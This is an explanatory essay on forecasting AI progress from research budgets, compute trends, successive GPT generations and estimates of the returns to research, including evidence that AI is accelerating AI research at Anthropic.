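# Predicting AI progress from research spending and from successive model generations

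## The two forecasts and the links they depend on

People often forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by extending a trend. One common trend is spending. AI companies spend several times more on computing each year than the year before, and a forecaster infers that their systems will become more capable too. Another is the improvement across successive models from a single company, especially OpenAI's GPT series. These are language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. GPT-4 could do much more than GPT-3, so a forecaster expects the next model to improve on GPT-4 by about as much.

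Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, about 90 times the $433 million of 2023. Epoch AI puts the growth in spending on compute (computing resources) at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Ninety times the spending does not make a model ninety times better in any sense a user could check, so the forecaster still has to estimate how much ability each extra dollar buys.

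The other argument extrapolates from model generations, the steps in a developer's numbered series. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that by 2030 developers will very likely be able to train a model that exceeds GPT-4 in scale as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. It adds that the result might be as drastic an advance as the one from GPT-2's rudimentary text in 2019 to GPT-4's problem-solving in 2023. Calculations of electricity and chip supply support the engineering estimate of scale, but the forecast of ability is an analogy with the earlier models. The analogy is somewhat plausible because OpenAI kept to one recipe for years, which Fortune (2025) described as building ever bigger models on ever more data for each successive version.

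### From money to capability

Both forecasts depend on the same chain. Spending pays for researchers and chips. These provide more computing for training and better training methods, which together reduce the errors a model makes when it predicts text. A model with fewer errors scores higher on tests, and the scores serve as a measure of useful ability. A forecast can fail at any one of these links even if the others hold.

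At the start of the chain, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates how much developers spent on training and what they spent it on. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, the largest expenses were specialised AI chips and staff, each costing tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up only 2–6% of the total. The cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval: 2.0x to 3.1x). These costs are amortised, so they include only the part of the chips' purchase price that corresponds to the share of their working life used for the training run.

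The chips' arithmetic is usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model, by default counting only the final training run. R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses to build its models, including experiments, data generation and final training runs. Confusing the two can lead to badly wrong forecasts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and about $9 billion in 2025, yet concludes that GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5.

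Researchers contribute mainly by finding methods that get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given performance, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay that uses these trends to argue for very fast progress, puts growth in training compute at about 4.5x a year and has the compute needed for a fixed performance falling by about 3x a year. Together, these rates make effective compute grow by more than 10x a year. Scale has probably contributed more than algorithmic efficiency so far. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, an older analysis, attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale.

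Compute and methods first show their effect in pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text or code in a large body of data. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model as it stands at the end of this phase is the base model. Its developers then measure how well it predicts text that it has not seen. For each token they take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and they average over all *N* tokens:

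loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

This is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models on its internal code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct next token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and about 40% for GPT-4. That difference looks very small, given how different users found the two models.

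Forecasters use loss because it falls smoothly as models grow. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that gives the loss as a function of model size, data and compute. Scores on tests of ability improve less smoothly. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood transcribed a conversation among OpenAI staff about how they trained that model. One of them said that test loss is predictable, but that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Pachocki also writes that it was not clear beforehand that particular skills would appear at the loss levels where they did.

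Models can also gain capability through post-training, which covers all training after pretraining and shapes how a model uses what it has learned. One part of it, reasoning training, uses reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) to teach a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss at all. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and likewise notes that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

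Some forecasters therefore leave out the loss and work from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with scored answers. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of doing this. In its "one-step" methods, compute or the release date predicts a benchmark score directly. In its "two-step" methods, compute or the release date first predicts a general measure of ability, which then predicts the score. That measure can be, for example, a rating from people's comparisons of models or a single number that captures what scores on many benchmarks have in common. Both kinds of method merge several links of the chain into one fitted line, which saves work but makes it harder to see which link failed when the forecast is wrong.

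### The GPT series and the factor of 100

The argument from generations rests on very few models. The compute figures below are Epoch AI's outside estimates. The value for GPT-3 is a lower bound, because Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* places GPT-2 below 10²³ FLOP and GPT-3 among the larger models that followed. The last column lists each model's new abilities, as Pachocki describes them.

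| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 × 10²¹ | Writing coherent paragraphs |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | above 10²³ | Picking up a task from a few examples |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Making good use of step-by-step reasoning |

Training compute rose about 10,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about 100-fold per generation if split evenly. This 100-fold step became a rule of thumb. Epoch AI uses it, and a speaker in the conversation that Lockwood transcribed confirmed that OpenAI treated each major number as "a 100x increment". The actual steps may not have been equal. GPT-3 used more than 10²³ FLOP, so the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was at least 50-fold and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was at most 200-fold.

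A half-number step is a factor of 10, because two successive increases of 10x make the 100x of a full step. A forecaster picturing a "GPT-4.5" in 2023 would therefore have imagined a model trained with about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That was about right. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put its pretraining compute at 10 times GPT-4's, in notes included in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*.

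The rule covers raw compute but not better methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute, which includes both, grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or roughly 300-fold to 1,000-fold per generation. Someone who predicts "another generation" should say whether they mean raw or effective compute, since a 100-fold increase in effective compute is much smaller than the increase between those GPT generations.

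The time between model generations also varies. GPT-3 followed GPT-2 within about a year, and GPT-4 took about three more. OpenAI's training compute grew by about 10x a year over those four years. Epoch AI puts growth across the industry at about 4x a year. At that pace, a further 10,000-fold increase would take between six and seven years, so the analogy with GPT-2 and GPT-4 points to the end of the decade rather than 2027.

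Version numbers are also a weak basis for a forecast because a company can choose them after seeing the results. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build a model called GPT-5. If OpenAI keeps whole numbers for models that impress, the large improvement at every whole number is partly a result of how it names its models. GPT-5 later broke the compute rule as well.

These problems matter more because there are so few generations to average over. Three models give two steps, which cannot show whether the gains are steady, growing or shrinking, particularly when the tests change between models. Adding GPT-4.5, whose improvements Karpathy found limited, gives half a step more. The steps also cannot isolate the effect of compute, because data and methods improved along with it. The difference between the raw and effective figures above implies that methods alone were worth a factor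 of 10 to 100 between GPT-2 and GPT-4. A forecaster who credits the whole improvement to compute will expect too much from a model that adds compute and little else. Forecasts with known outcomes are scarce too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can tell how far to trust a method.

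### Three questions for any forecast

Anyone judging either kind of forecast can ask whether the input will keep growing, whether the link between input and output will stay the same, and whether the output measures what we care about.

Growth in the input is the easiest of these to investigate, since power stations and chip factories take years to build and their owners announce plans. Epoch AI examined electricity, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays inside very large training runs. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity the most likely limit and chip production next, though somebody would have to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. There are also signs that the fastest growth in spending cannot last. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5x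 a year since 2024, well below the 4x growth in Anthropic's spending. A buyer whose spending grows faster than the computing power sold is taking a larger share of it or paying higher prices, and neither can continue indefinitely.

Even the past growth rate of training compute is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 90% confidence interval of 1.5x to 11.8x a year for 2022–2024. Over three years, the low end compounds to about 3 times the compute and the high end to more than 1,600 times.

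The link between input and output is harder to check in advance, because it can hold for years and then shift. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extending the 2022–2025 trend would not have predicted this change. The lines plot loss against release date, so they do not show whether OpenAI used more compute or got a larger improvement from each unit of it. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI's own contribution to the work.

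A link can also weaken because a different ingredient runs short. In the conversation about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's staff said that compute had been the main constraint on their work up to GPT-4, but that data had begun to hold them back in some respects with GPT-4.5. Forecasters could not have learned about this data constraint from the earlier compute trend.

A forecast may also predict the wrong output. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people want done, and benchmarks saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. According to Pachocki, the tests of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by GPT-4, and Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks into a single score per model, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Another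 is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

These measures last longer, but they still describe performance on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had released on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that models completed in real work would have taken a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the figure upward, and about nine minutes at Google. The time horizons he inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Part of that gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction,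 the benchmark-based estimates would be three to four times too long.

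## Forecasting from research money and researcher numbers

To forecast how much a research budget will add to algorithmic efficiency, we need a formula that links the two. The usual one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research input (the amount of research a field does per year), it is:

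growth rate of *A* = θ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra research speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the rate at which the same researchers can raise it.

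The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or *r*. It matters because of what happens when progress is steady. Write *g*(A) and *g*(R) for the growth rates of efficiency and research input. Taking logarithms of the equation and differentiating over time gives:

rate of change of ln *g*(A) = λ × *g*(R) − β × *g*(A)

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, so *g*(A) = *r* × *g*(R), which means efficiency grows *r* times as fast as research input. These are continuous growth rates, so if research input triples every year, efficiency is multiplied by 3^*r* every year, which is 1.7 if *r* is 0.5, 3 if *r* is 1 and 4.7 if *r* is 1.4.

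However, a budget in dollars has to be converted into *R*, because a company that doubles its researchers' pay spends more but gets no extra research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to calculate the growth of *R*. One is to subtract the growth in research input prices from the growth in spending. The other is to average the growth rates of the inputs themselves (researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that help with research), weighting each by its share of spending.

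Rough figures from their paper illustrate the second method. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown by 2–3x a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown by about 3.3x a year. If staff doubles each year and compute makes up the other two-thirds of the cost, research input grows by 2^(1/3) × 3.3^(2/3), or about 2.8x a year. If *r* is 1, efficiency also grows by about 2.8x a year.

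### Growing budgets and flat budgets

The steady-state result holds only while research input keeps growing. The table compares three cases in which efficiency has been tripling every year and both λ and β are 1. In the first, research input continues to triple each year. In the second, it stops growing. In the third, it triples once, immediately, and then stays constant.

| Years from now | Input triples every year | Input stays flat | Input triples once, then stays flat |
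|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.1x | 4.3x |
| 2 | 9x | 3.2x | 7.6x |
| 3 | 27x | 4.3x | 10.9x |
| 5 | 243x | 6.5x | 17.5x |

With flat input, efficiency still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year, falling to about 20% in the fifth year. The single large increase gives the best result after one year but falls behind the growing budget by the second year.

This is why a forecaster who knows only this year's headcount or budget can predict so little. Two research fields that each employ 10,000 people can progress at very different rates. If a field's workforce has tripled every year and still does, the same equation predicts that efficiency will triple this year. If the workforce tripled every year until ten years ago and has stayed at 10,000 since, efficiency will rise by only about 10%, because the same number of people are now looking for much harder improvements.

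A slowdown in funding also takes time to have its full effect, and the delay depends on β, even when *r* is the same. A permanent 1% rise in research input eventually raises efficiency by *r* per cent. If efficiency is tripling every year, half of that gain in efficiency takes about eight months to arrive when β is 1 and about two years when β is 0.3.

### Estimates of *r*

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Its most striking case was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

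For chips, *r* was high, at about 5. Research effort rose 18-fold over some four decades, or about 7% a year, while transistor counts grew by about 35% a year in continuous terms. Research productivity can fall even when *r* is this high, because at any finite *r* a constant growth rate needs more and more researchers. A forecast depends on how much progress came with the extra research. That was much less for the US economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues' results imply an *r* of about 0.32.

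Tamay Besiroglu applied this kind of analysis to machine learning in *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and also found falling research productivity. He measured research output by models' scores on benchmarks in areas such as computer vision and language processing. These benchmarks have a maximum score, so some of the decline could come from the tests rather than from the research.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates *r* for several kinds of software. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Whenever its developers adopt a change, they measure how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement. To measure research input, it counted the tests developers ran on proposed changes. The resulting *r* was 0.83, with a standard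 error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible.

For four other areas, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which it compared with the number of researchers publishing on the subject. It was in effect estimating *r* from one data point per area. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was significantly above 1.

| Area | Central estimate of *r* | Measure of research input |
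|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | Researchers |
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Publishing authors |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Publishing authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Publishing authors |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 3.5 | Publishing authors |
| Language models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | Staff and compute |

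The central values for the four weaker cases come from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson interpret the same results more boldly than Epoch AI does and conclude that *r* is probably above 1. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess, which has the best data, while Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, which is closest to modern AI. They also report that Epoch AI's preliminary analysis of language models found an *r* at least as high. I don't think we can tell from the estimates themselves whether data quality or similarity to modern AI should count for more.

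The uncertainty in *r* matters for ordinary forecasts too. Eth and Davidson give a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision. If the number of authors doubles every year, the low end implies a fivefold gain in efficiency over three years and the high end a gain of nearly 150-fold. Each *r* also applies only to the input it was estimated from, so multiplying an *r* based on author counts by the growth of a company's budget gives a wrong forecast.

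A more direct approach is to record how much work each improvement takes. METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, and that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of human work. A 33-fold gain is about 350 such steps, so the full speed-up took some 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. METR considers the 16-hour figure very uncertain. It is also an average, and *r* depends on how much the hours per step rose between the first improvements and the last.

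### Research as a series of trials

Some forecasters care less about a rate of progress than about the date of a particular breakthrough. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021) estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, by treating research as a series of trials. Each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and every failure is evidence that the chance is low. If the first trial had a 1 in *N* chance and *n* trials have failed, then:

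chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(*N* + *n*)

In the simplest version, each trial is a calendar year. Davidson starts the count in 1956, when AI research became a field, and his central assumption is a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year. After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364, and the chance of success between 2021 and the end of 2036 was 16/379, or about 4%.

The amount of research done varies from year to year, so Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, or a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. A doubling of either is about 70 trials, however long it takes. A rapidly growing field gets through many trials a year. A field with a constant workforce gets through fewer each year than the year before, because every new researcher-year is a smaller percentage of the total.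 Its yearly probability of success therefore falls, which corresponds to the earlier result for a flat budget.

Davidson's central estimate across these versions was about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately left out how close current systems are to the goal, which makes the method useful as a starting point when little else is known. Anyone using it today therefore has to revise the result heavily to account for what models can already do. The result also depends on the assumed chance of success on the first trial, which cannot be determined from data.

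### Why the true value of *r* is hard to find

AI companies build on research that they did not pay for. Residual connections, which help very deep networks to train, came from work on image recognition and are now a standard part of language models. A forecaster who counts only the companies' own staff and compute leaves this research out. Suppose efficiency and the companies' research input both triple each year, which gives an *r* of 1. If total research, including universities and neighbouring fields, only doubled each year, the true *r* would be about 1.6. Counting every paper in neighbouring fields would overcorrect, since most of them contribute nothing to language models.

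Researcher numbers and compute have grown quickly at the same time, so their effects are also hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances give larger gains in large training runs. If so, some of the efficiency we credit to researchers would not have appeared without growth in training compute, and an *r* estimated from years when compute grew quickly would be too high for a period in which it stops growing.

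The objection that changes the estimates most is that compute can be a bottleneck, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If compute makes up two-thirds of research input and labour one-third, as in the calculation above, doubling the number of researchers without adding compute multiplies research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The returns to labour alone are then a third of *r*. This lowers the estimate for computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.5, and SAT solvers are the only software area in the table that stays above 1.

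That calculation still lets extra labour partly make up for missing compute. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. His equations imply that if machines take over half of the tasks and start out as cost-effective as people, even infinitely good machines would speed up research by at most 4x with moderately strong bottlenecks, and by at most 2x if every task is strictly necessary. In the short run, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% multiplied by their share of research spending, so by at most 1%.

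Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. That helps if small experiments are informative, but if researchers have to test their ideas at close to the scale of the largest models, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to estimate how far labour can replace compute from how companies responded to changing prices.

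### Experiments that could measure *r*

More data of the same kind will not separate the effects of labour and compute when the two grow together, so researchers have proposed varying them on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. If teams with twice the staff and the same compute progress almost as fast as teams with twice as much of both, compute is not much of a bottleneck. This experiment would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with double the researchers, double the compute, or both.

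Such a trial could measure λ and the compute bottleneck within months. Measuring β would take longer because it describes how progress slows as improvements accumulate, so the same teams would need to continue for several rounds. Other experiments could test new methods in both small and large training runs, or hold the training data fixed to find out how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. Few organisations have enough compute to run these tests at the scale of the largest models.

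Companies could also publish more of the data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, staff numbers split between researchers and engineers, and research spending broken down by input. With these figures, outsiders could at least calculate *g*(A) and *g*(R) for the same company and years.

### When AI does part of the research

So far, research input has grown only because companies hired people and bought computing. If AI systems do the research, research input also grows as the systems improve. In the extreme case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research input is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to *A*^(λ−β). As efficiency rises, its growth therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and slows down if *r* is below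 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with AI researchers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two months its two papers have doubled efficiency, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling needs only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress can be fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in just under a year.

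AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for partial automation. Progress accelerates without any growth in people or compute if the following product exceeds 1:

*r* × (rise in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability gained per unit of ln *A*)

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and take *r* to be about 1, based on past growth rates. Judging from past models, a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute, or one unit on the natural logarithmic scale, adds about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

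To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

Different assumptions could move this result in either direction. The fourfold gain is self-reported and applies only to labour. If labour is a third of research input, total research effort rose only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency has been growing by 10x a year rather than 3x. With the same growth in research input, that would put *r* at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. METR (2026), a note by two of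 the paper's authors, describes the calibration as a very loose first draft and says that an extended, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself.

The least certain quantity is how much AI already helps researchers. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4–2x. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The gains may also shrink. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares autonomous agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave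 the harder ones to people.

Past funding trends cannot show whether the feedback from AI to research will be weak or strong, because AI contributed almost nothing to research during most of the years they cover. Efficiency would have grown at the same rate in those years either way. Dividing *g*(A) by *g*(R) as a shortcut also assumes steady growth, which strong feedback would end.

The feedback also doesn't show up clearly in the usual inputs once it begins. In a chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Headcount doesn't include this input, and a company's total compute bill combines it with other uses. A forecaster who relies on headcount would see efficiency grow faster for no apparent reason and could mistake this for a higher *r*.

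The most direct evidence so far comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data. METR's main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

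If these scores follow effective compute, and training compute was growing by 4.5x a year and efficiency by 3x, then effective compute can grow 1.9 times as fast, with training compute keeping its old pace, only if the exponential growth rate of efficiency roughly triples. Efficiency would then grow about 30x a year, and with *r* at 1, ordinary research input would have to grow just as fast to sustain that. Epoch AI puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4x a year, so a forecast based on the budget would have missed most of the change.

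The size of the acceleration is disputable, however. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. According to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (Infobae, 2026), METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check.

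The cause is harder still to verify. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not account for how long it has lasted. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute does not fully answer this objection, since a company can also spend its compute budget on experiments. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

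Better models can also increase the research budget by bringing in revenue and investment that pay for more researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that revenue at AI companies is growing around 3x a year, though investors still finance much of the spending. A forecast that predicts capability from an assumed budget leaves out this effect, and disappointing models could reduce the funding it assumes.

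## Turning a budget into training compute

Spending forecasts usually start from a company's total budget, whereas scaling laws need the number of FLOP in the final training run. To get from one to the other, take the share of the budget that pays for R&D compute, then the share of R&D compute that goes into final training runs, and multiply the remaining dollars by the number of operations a dollar buys:

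training compute = total spending × R&D compute share × final-run share × FLOP per dollar

FLOP per dollar depends on the chip, its price and how busy it is:

FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) / price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use an Nvidia chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assume 15–35% utilisation in pretraining and a rental price of $1.50–$3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.45 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

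Anthropic's accounts give a full example. They appeared in October 2026 in its S-1, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so it spent about $17 billion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion of this went to compute for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how much it spent on final training runs, so the table uses the 10% that Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI.

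| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Revenue plus operating loss | $17.0 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | 53% of spending | $8.95 billion |
| R&D compute | 66% of compute | $5.93 billion |
| Final training runs | 10% of R&D compute | $0.59 billion |
| Training compute | 4.45 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Only about 3.5% of the money reaches the final runs. If that share could be as high as 23%, and utilisation and price can take any value in Denain and Wu's ranges, the result could be anywhere between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecaster who knows a budget exactly may therefore still not know the training compute to within a factor of ten. The estimate is also a total for all the models Anthropic trained in those six months, and it treats Anthropic's mixture of Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD chips as if they were all one older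 Nvidia model.

### How developers divide their compute

The 10% comes from an estimate that about $500 million of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. At 4.45 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, $500 million buys 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to the usual estimate for GPT-4.5 alone, though the money also paid for smaller models.

Denain and Wu could repeat the calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on a single video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if that model and the rest of its family are excluded.

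Companies behind the leaders would plausibly put a larger share of their spending into final runs, since they can copy methods that others paid to discover. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle it. The percentages also measure spending rather than compute. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle between runs and lose time to failed jobs and debugging.

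The share of the total budget spent on R&D compute varies between companies. Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts and press reports implies 42% for Anthropic in 2025, 45% for MiniMax and 59% for Z.ai. The share can also change quickly within a company. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's total compute bill grew 3.8-fold, but its spending on training, research and internal use grew 4.9-fold by Tom's Hardware's figures, because serving customers took a smaller share. A forecast based on the total bill would have missed that extra growth, which cannot continue for long because the R&D share cannot exceed 100%.

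### Growth rates of cost and compute

If the shares stay constant they drop out of the calculation, which leaves:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. At those rates, spending has to grow by 5/1.49, or about 3.4x a year. The same page reports that training costs have grown 3.5x a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because estimates of training costs start from the amount of hardware and its price.

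Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x for annual growth in training compute, which includes the lower rates that other forecasts use. Growth in cost is less certain. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) implies 2.8x a year, and the estimate for 2016 onwards was 2.4x. Over four years, costs rise 33-fold at 2.4x a year and 150-fold at 3.5x, so a forecaster has to decide which period the next few years will resemble.

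The 3.4x falls between the growth in compute spending at OpenAI, 3x a year, and at Anthropic, 4x a year. Multiplying these rates by 1.49 gives about 4.5x and 6x more computing each year, compared with the 5x trend. But a company may spend none of the increase on the final training run, as probably happened with GPT-5.

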